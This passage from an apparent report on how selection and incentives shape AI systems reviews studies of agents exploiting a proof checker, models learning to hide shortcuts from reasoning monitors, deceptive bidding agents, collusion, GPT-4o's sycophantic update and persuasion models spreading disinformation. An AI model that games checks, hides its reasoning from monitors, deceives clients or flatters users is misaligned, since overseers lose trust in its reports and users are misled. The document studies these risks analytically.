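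Mathematical proof is about as objective as a criterion can be, and it has sometimes worked very well. Lo and Zhao recount OpenAI's announcement that around 10,000 of its agents had taken about 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

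But automated checkers can have flaws too. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved conjectures. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned them that cheating would be detected. The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. One of them then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs and described it in the agents' shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the checker began accepting invalid proofs for the remaining problems, which would have looked like a sudden burst of progress to anyone who saw only the scores.

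Objective tests still have an advantage, since a developer can fix a flaw in a checker once and rerun every proof, while people's susceptibility to flattery is much harder to fix. The main limitation of objective tests is that much of what people want from AI, such as honest advice, can't be tested automatically. A developer that relied only on objective criteria could not select for those qualities, so they would persist only if they happened to go with high scores.

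### Interactions that the model leaves out

In the DeepMind experiment, the exploit spread because agents read about it, not because one agent designed another. Harris's model leaves out all communication between AIs, along with coalitions and strategic competition between lineages. Its tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of old ones, which developers do regularly. These omissions could make the model too optimistic or too pessimistic. Sharing can spread a method of cheating much faster than descent does, but it can also spread a warning. Infobae reports that 14% of the agents used the exploit, including 5% that held back at first, while 24% refused to use it and in some cases reported the others. The remaining 62% never noticed it.

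AIs in the model also can't adjust how they design successors in response to what people do, whereas real systems pay some attention to their evaluators. OpenAI has found that its models increasingly reason about feedback and oversight during tests, even when the task mentions neither, and calls this "metagaming". A system would have to do this to get around a safeguard deliberately, though it isn't harmful in itself. OpenAI also warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the models write. If AIs can work out what evaluators check for, the rare deception strategy that people seldom catch may soon become more common.

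### Faster search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao's November 2026 paper covers how fast AIs adapt, which Harris's theorem does not. Their simulated individuals choose between two actions, and the population grows fastest when the share choosing each action matches that action's chance of success. The environment then changes, and the ideal share for one action jumps from 40% to 60%.

Besides selection and inherited learning, the paper models agent-directed evolution, in which agents generate modified versions of themselves, have an evaluator compare them, and keep the best. Even with one modified version per generation, this recovers 99% of the lost growth in 6.2 generations, compared with about 145 for selection alone and 22 for selection with inherited learning. Each generation, an average modification closes a quarter of the gap between the agents' behaviour and the ideal, and learning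 closes a tenth of what remains, so about 68% of the gap is left. After six generations, less than 10% of the original gap is left. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it has fallen to about 1% of its original level. Generating more versions helps less and less, because no single modification can close more than half the gap in these simulations. Recovery takes 4.1 generations with five versions per generation and about 3.7 with twenty.

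All of this assumes that the evaluator measures the right thing. Lo and Zhao prove that if the evaluator has the wrong target, agents approach that target just as quickly, and searching harder gets them there sooner. The agents' measured performance keeps improving, but they never reach the best behaviour.

Selection can eventually correct the error in this model, because real outcomes, not the evaluator's scores, determine who reproduces. But this can be very slow. Suppose the evaluator's target is 55% when the ideal is 60%, and one individual in 10,000 already behaves ideally and passes this on. The others get close to 55% within about six generations. After that, the ideal lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation than the others, so it needs roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population. If nobody had behaved ideally at the start, selection would never correct the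 error.

Harris's model lacks even this slow correction. In the model, a program's reproductive success is the computing power that evaluators give it, so nothing else holds back a program that fools them.

### A penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to scan that reasoning for signs of cheating. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

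Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the detailed figures, which come from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% during training, but features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

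If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted the terms would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts, because the model might have found more of them during training anyway. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning remained useful.

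An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, studied the same problem deliberately. It found that GPT-4o was far better at catching a stronger model, o3-mini, exploiting coding tests when it could read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents as long as the training pressure was light. Under strong pressure, models learned to hide their intentions, as thezvi recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The blogger concludes that developers should never train on the method they use to detect misbehaviour.

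Google tries to follow a similar rule. According to a passage from its report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and instead uses what they find to fix the training tasks. Google gives up a convenient way to penalise shortcuts, but fixing the tasks removes the reward for taking them and gives the model no extra reason to hide them.

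### Visible and actual benignness

Rewarding a system for looking benign makes it more benign only if looking benign is easier for a system that is benign. Meeting this condition was hardly a problem with the foxes, but a model's written reasoning can differ greatly from what the model does.

A small example shows how a penalty can make this worse. Suppose honest work on a difficult task earns an average of 0.6 points and a shortcut earns 1. With no penalty, the model gains by taking the shortcut but gains nothing by hiding it. A penalty of 0.5 for mentioning shortcuts reduces an open one to 0.5 points, which is less than honest work earns. A silent shortcut still earns 1, so the model now gains half a point by hiding it. If developers instead examined the solutions and caught half of all shortcuts, whether or not the model mentioned them, the same penalty would reduce a shortcut's average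 score only to 0.75. They would have to raise the penalty above 0.8 to make honest work the best choice.

Good behaviour can also be a poor guide to how a system behaves when nobody is checking. Thezvi quotes Argon's reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Argon decided against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason, taken literally, would not apply if Argon were sure nobody would find out.

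According to thezvi, Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. If this holds for other models, capability and deception aren't independent, as Harris assumes they are, and transparent systems have an advantage on demanding work. That advantage would shrink as models learned to do more reasoning without writing it down. Developers may also miss such abilities at first. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

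### From one model to a population

The Google run trained a single model. The model attempted tasks, and after each batch the training program adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Behaviours varied, and Google's scoring rules determined which ones became more common, but there were no competing systems, with some leaving more copies than others. Harris's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the run, and we can't use it to estimate how fast deceptive systems would spread through a market.

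Penalising the visible sign of a shortcut has the same effect whether developers are adjusting one model or choosing among many. It favours whatever produces the shortcut without the sign. The accident would have become selection in the full sense if Google had compared several models by how often they mentioned shortcuts, released the one that mentioned them least, and built its next models from that one.

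Choosing among finished models usually puts less pressure on a test than training does, because training can try millions of behaviours while a developer may have only a few models to compare. Even so, if one candidate model in 20 hides its shortcuts, and hiding them always gives the best score, a developer who picks the best of ten candidates has a 40% chance of choosing one that hides them.

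## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Google's accident involved only one model, but other researchers have set up small populations of language-model agents that compete for points or money. Successful agents can usually pass something on. Because the researchers write the rules, they can run similar populations under different rules and see whether a different kind of agent wins. Showing that an incentive reverses a harmful variant's advantage requires this comparison. An experiment with only one set of rules can show that cooperation or deception is possible, but not what would change it.

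### The 2024 donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which developers have long since replaced. Each population had 12 agents running the same model. Every agent started with 10 units of a resource, and in each of 12 rounds half of the agents could give units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. All the agents end up with more if everyone gives, but each agent keeps more of its own units by giving nothing.

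No two agents met twice, so a donor couldn't expect the recipient to return the favour. The donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The game therefore tests indirect reciprocity, which depends on reputation.

Each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence before playing. After the 12 rounds, the richer half of the population survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified versions of the strategies. This continued for 10 generations, with five runs per model.

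Average wealth rose across the generations only with Claude, in three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average. In the other two, it gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold. All five GPT-4o populations became slightly poorer. Several Gemini populations improved for a while and then collapsed.

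Claude's success may be partly due to selection. In six generations of its best run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. This suggests that Claude agents gave less to free-riders. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this effect belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. Claude may simply tend to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them. The experiment had no population without selection, so it could not separate the two effects.

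In a second version, donors could also spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude populations became richer on average, and GPT-4o populations changed little. Gemini populations became much poorer because their agents punished in 14.29% of encounters. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, so the punishments can't have removed many free-riders. The threat of punishment may have deterred free-riding, or these five runs may just have started better.

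The donor game shows that cooperation can survive selection in some populations. It doesn't show that reputation or punishment reversed a selfish advantage, because nobody measured how well a selfish strategy did with and without them. The game also had only nine rounds of selection. In that time, a variant with a 10% advantage that started at 1% of a large population would reach 2.3%, and the game's population of 12 was too small to contain a variant that rare.

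### Rules that make defection unprofitable

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules using newer models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and kept GPT-4o for comparison. Each model was told to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In this version of the dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns one point more, whatever the other player does.

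The researchers played every combination of models against each other and then simulated 1,000 steps of selection with replicator dynamics. In the standard form of this method, the share $x_i$ of type $i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

where $f_i$ is the type's average payoff and $\bar{f}$ is the population's. What a new agent inherits here is the choice of model, as if users kept switching to whichever model was earning more.

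The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Equal shares of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can play on agents' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not simulated |
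| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | not simulated |

Without an added rule, selection removed the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most games. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection increased cooperation instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can agree to a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator gives the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so a player always scores one point less by defecting, instead of one point more.

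This is good evidence that an incentive can reverse the advantage of defecting, but selection accounted for the smaller part of the effect. The models could read the rules, and contracts raised the average from 7% to 80% before selection began. Selection also favoured competence. At the start, GPT-4o had the lowest average payoff of the six models under repetition, mediation and contracts, partly because it sometimes picked its move at random to stay unpredictable, even when it had worked out the best one.

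Reputation worked much less well. Agents met a new partner each round and could see up to three rounds of the partner's record. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and adding the records of earlier partners worsened the average result. In the donor game, by contrast, shortening the record to one round weakened cooperation among Claude agents. Tewolde and colleagues could not put reputation through the same selection process because its results don't reduce to payoffs between fixed opponents, so it's unclear whether reputation among current models would survive selection.

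A reputation system also needs someone to keep the records. *Talk Judge Cooperate Gossip Driven Indirect Reciprocity in Self Interested LLM Agents* criticises the donor game for giving every agent access to a central record of what others had done, and studies gossip between agents as an alternative. Gossip needs no central record-keeper, but agents could lie about each other.

### Large groups and readable code

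Cooperation is harder to maintain in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or collective. The model had written its strategies in advance as computer code, which made it cheap to run 2,000 generations 100 times over. In each generation, every user compared results with one random peer and copied the peer's model and attitude with probability

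$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the user's payoff and $\pi_j$ the peer's, both scaled from 0 to 1. A peer who scored 0.1 higher was copied 52.5% of the time and one who scored 0.1 lower 47.5% of the time. This is a weak preference, but 2,000 generations are enough for it to matter.

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games. Collective users ended at 9% to 19% of the population, and total payoffs were 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. Groups of four did much better in a game about sharing a natural resource, where 56% of users were collective and payoffs reached 91% on the same scale. In a game about paying for a public good, 40% were collective and payoffs reached 65%. In the third game, which required a minimum number of contributors, only 18% were collective.

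Willis and colleagues attribute the better results to group selection, since a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators and to outperform the rest. But in the public-good game, agents in smaller groups also had less to gain from selfishness, even without competition between groups. The game doubles all contributions and shares them equally, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four and only 3% in a group of 64.

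Newer models may still cooperate well in small populations. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four models under selection in populations of 12, with successful strategies replacing others one at a time. A bias towards cooperation persisted. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, although OpenAI's GPT-4o had come last in the donor game, so the 2024 ranking of developers is no longer a useful guide. The paper does not establish whether its results differ from Willis and colleagues' because of the population size or the way selection worked.

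Another possible safeguard is to let agents read each other's code before they play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave the model Kimi K2 one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or do so using deception where it helps. Over ten rounds, agents wrote programs to play for them and revised these after seeing the opponent's last program. The researchers then applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs.

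In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a harder game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, plain payoff maximisers displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents. Readable code made cooperation possible in the first game but didn't sustain it in the second. The experiment didn't include a comparison with hidden code, so it can't show how much transparency contributed.

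### Markets that select for the wrong trait

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tests how payment changes selection. The researchers gave 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that used a reworded version of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

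In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In the other, errors carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token (a fragment of text) they produced. Agents had no information about the payments or possible bankruptcy, and no memory of earlier rounds.

Over ten runs, accuracy in the first market rose from 37% to 94%. In the second, it fell from 37% to 10%, while average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. The surviving prompts in the second market told agents to answer quickly and show no working. None of the agents was trying to cheat its customers. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate, so a charge for writing also selected against accuracy, much as breeding foxes for tameness changed their stress hormones.

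Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control that the donor game lacked, replacing two random agents each round with copies of random survivors. Accuracy in these populations rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it suggests that Claude tends to rewrite prompts in ways that encourage careful work. Selection may therefore explain only about half of the rise in the first market. The result in the second market is more convincing because selection had to overcome any such tendency.

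Nobody ran a market that charged agents for both tokens and errors, but the final averages allow a rough estimate of its effect. The careful agents used 283 more tokens per problem than the terse ones and made errors 84 percentage points less often. A fine above about 337 units per error would therefore favour the careful agents. If the fine stayed at 500, customers would have to catch at least two thirds of the errors for the careful agents to keep their advantage, so catching a slim majority would not be enough.

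*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a similar problem in coding agents when a search evolves the software around them. When the search rewards only working code, the agents stop once the code appears to work and leave out security measures. When it rewards only security, they write secure code that often fails at its task. Adding the two scores together doesn't fully solve the problem, because the search gives up security whenever working code is easier to improve. Throughout the search, the proposed method tries to raise whichever score is worse.

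### Agents that learn from their own results

In some experiments, agents revise their own behaviour rather than being replaced by other agents. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' claims. After one session, the agents reflected on the outcome and rewrote their own instructions.

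All six models then won more often and deceived the client in a larger share of their turns, even without explicit permission to deceive. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%. Since deception was already common and rose much less than the win rate, the agents may have won mainly by making better-targeted bids. Agents instructed to become more honest could also win, and Gemini won every contract this way. But Gemini and Kimi still deceived in about 40% of their turns, and they made more false claims per session than agents without such instructions.

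Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that rare alternatives can't spread in a population that uses it. They didn't test this, because there was no population and each agent revised its instructions only once. The client also never found out whether the winner could do the work, so the agents had no incentive to avoid lying. The experiment shows that deception can persist when nobody checks, but it doesn't show that deception would succeed against a client who did.

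Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that agents can drift away from their training after release. Each new prompt includes a record of earlier choices and rewards, and the model adjusts its behaviour to fit that record without any change to its parameters.

In their first setting, "self-interested exploration", the researchers trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool on mathematical problems. Agents earned 1.2 points for solving an easy problem and 5 for a hard one, but lost 0.7 points for using the tool or 0.2 for reasoning without it. They built up experience of easy problems over five rounds, during which the researchers also tested them on hard ones. In the version trained with GRPO, which reinforces the better of several attempts, tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2% and accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. In the version trained with DPO,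 which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tool use fell from 59.2% to 28.7% and accuracy from 62.4% to 49%. The original model, which had neither kind of training, fell only from 54.8% to 50.3% in accuracy and finished ahead of both.

The name of this setting is misleading, because the drift hurt the agents themselves. The GRPO version saved about 0.2 points per hard problem by using the tool less, but lost 0.7 points through wrong answers. A habit that worked on easy problems had carried over to hard ones. This is a failure of reliability, but it's weak evidence that agents become selfish.

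The second setting, "imitative strategy diffusion", is closer to selection because successful behaviour spreads between agents. Eight agents running a larger Qwen model decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Every agent then saw the others' choices and the outcomes.

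When collusion needed only four agents to succeed, training against it lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO, but the rate rose again over the following rounds. In one GRPO run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, collusion declined, often to almost nothing by the last round.

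A rough calculation helps explain the difference. If eight agents each collude 35.7% of the time, independently, at least four do so in 31% of groups, but at least six do so in only 3%. A higher threshold makes early successes rare, so agents have little to imitate. Han and colleagues therefore show that an incentive can reverse an advantage, as well as override training. In a further test of imitation, two sides bargained over a number for six rounds. The DPO-trained model mostly kept to its assigned side throughout, while the untrained version increasingly drifted from it. All of this drift came from the record in the prompt, so clearing that record should undo it, but would not undo a change in the model's parameters.

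Collusion is a form of cooperation, so a population that did well in the donor game might also be good at fixing prices. Vallinder and Hughes warn of this, as do Tewolde and colleagues. Whether cooperation helps people depends on who receives the payoffs and who is left out of the game. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, the payoffs stand for what users gain, so cooperation would benefit those users. The collusion game doesn't represent the customers whom the colluders' success might harm. Pilgrim and colleagues come closest to measuring benefit to people separately from an agent's own success, because a wrong answer is bad for the customer whether or not the market penalises the agent for it.

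## When audiences do the selecting

Pilgrim and colleagues could fine agents for wrong answers because every problem in their market had a known solution. Much of what people ask chatbots has no known correct answer, so developers rely partly on whether people like the replies. Approval is easy to collect, but people usually give it before they find out whether a reply was true or the advice was good. A trait that wins approval at first can therefore spread even if it does harm later. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days.

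### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI repeatedly adjusted its personality. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company makes such updates by first training the model on example responses, then reinforcing the model's own responses that score well on several reward signals. These signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

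The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. But OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering people, or agreeing with them when they are wrong).

Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 3 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 3 points lower on each of two new signals. Adding either new signal alone, at 30% of the total weight, leaves the honest reply ahead by 1.2 points. Adding both at 30% each puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.6 points.

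Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

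The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Here selection favoured a harmful trait, and the developer then reversed it. Training made flattering replies more common within one model, much as the misapplied penalty made hidden shortcuts more common in Google's model. The A/B test then compared two models, and users' approval helped to decide which one OpenAI kept. Boudry and Friederich would call this breeding, since OpenAI controlled every copy. That control also let OpenAI reverse the change quickly, by switching everyone back to the old version, which it still had.

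It also helped that the flattery was blatant. A version only slightly more sycophantic than the last might have passed the same tests and stayed in use. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, points to accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions and says the update made an existing pattern much worse. Restoring the previous version therefore probably reduced the problem without removing it.

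OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. This commitment is a designed incentive in this report's sense, because a sycophantic version can now be blocked however popular it is.

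### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would watch usage before deciding how long to keep older models.

The dispute continued while GPT-4o was still available. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). In November, seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

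OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It retired the model as planned, but business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Campaigners answered that the 0.1% figure was misleading, since ChatGPT moved people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. They had a fair objection to treating the figure as a measure of preference. The figure could also represent a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 is half a million.

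The campaign continued after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. A petition to keep it had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, and more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in February. Campaigners first asked for the model back, then asked OpenAI to publish the model's parameters or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded. Developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI now lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the last dated text versions.

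Many of these users valued GPT-4o as more than a tool. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first removal in August 2025. Over a third of posters treated the model as more than a tool and over a fifth called it a companion, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which cites a report in Wired. Wu collected 61,846 posts from a longer period and found that people also doubted whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

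VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* relays one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of a problem, because the model catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. In terms of fitness, this is partly right. Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about 190 days after it stopped being the default, apart from the few days when it was missing. GPT-4o also influenced its successors. OpenAI says that feedback from its users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm ChatGPT is.

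But users' attachment to a model doesn't prove that it harms them. 量子位 cites a Forbes report that some autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out and express their feelings. One group of campaigners asked specifically for the March 2025 version, which predates the flattering update. GPT-4o's successors may not even have been colder, since *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that the change was not in empathy.

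Warmth is also different from sycophancy, though the two are hard to separate in training. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by three of the same researchers, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If OpenAI wanted to pass on only warmth, it had to test for sycophancy separately.

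### Models trained to win an audience

OpenAI had no rival in its own A/B test, but when several sellers or politicians use AI to compete for the same audience, each has a reason to train on whatever wins. El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title refers to a 2014 essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice things they value.

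El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They report that harmful content appeared even when they explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

The audience was another model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters with different biographies. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down its thoughts and picked the message it preferred.

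El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the losing message. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's written thoughts, which might show what parts of a message had worked.

To measure harm, GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged misrepresented products, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Human evaluators checked the flags for accuracy. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its untrained version, where 50% is a tie, and the share of messages flagged. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

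| Job and type of harm | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
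| Elections, populism | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% |
| Elections, populism | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |
| Social media, unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.7%, 1.9% |
| Social media, unsafe encouragement | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.2%, 1.4% |

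Flagged content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social-media posts, which contained less disinformation after either kind of training but still won more often.

The trade-off is less tidy than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in harmful content. Its social-media figures, a 7.5-point gain and 188.6% more disinformation, do come from the same model.

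Many of the percentage increases are also large only because harm was rare initially. If each test product got one pitch, Llama's 14% rise means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's disinformation posts, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

If the flags caught most of the false claims, deception can't be the main reason the models won more sales. With text feedback, Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points and its rate of misleading pitches by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen's misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in sales. Deception could have mattered more in Qwen's social-media posts, where by the same reasoning it could explain up to two fifths of the gain.

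When deception contributes so little to success, a seller could check every pitch against the product description, discard the misleading ones and keep nearly all of the extra sales. The seller still needs an incentive to do this, since false claims mostly harm the customer.

El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that the persuasion works on real readers, but participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the original description did not mention. A buyer who found that the case wasn't silicone could have returned it or left a bad review, but the study didn't follow either simulated or real customers past their choice of description.

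There doesn't seem to be a direct replication yet. The study mainly compares trained models with untrained ones, so some of the extra harm may come from training a model on its own writing, whatever the audience preferred. Pilgrim and colleagues addressed a similar problem with a control in which survival was random. Also, only the sales result has been checked against people. El and Zou cite a study in which GPT-4's predictions of social-science experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real results, but they also cite several warnings that simulated people can give misleading results. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses a stricter test, scoring simulated audiences against what people did in randomised field experiments, such as which headlines they clicked.

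A penalty may not be enough to change how a model behaves. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents chose posts to earn karma, the points social-media users award, and a platform removed some posts of a kind the paper calls Tier 5. When the researchers raised the announced chance of removal from 30% to 50%, Tier 5 choices earned an average of 504 karma, compared with 3,076 for other choices, but the agents didn't choose Tier 5 posts any less often. In a separate test, adding a rule that eliminated agents according to their karma raised the share of Tier 5 choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. In the first test, the penalty made Tier 5 posts a worse choice, but agents that keep making worse choices become rarer only if someone replaces them with agents that do better.

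### Immediate approval and lasting benefit

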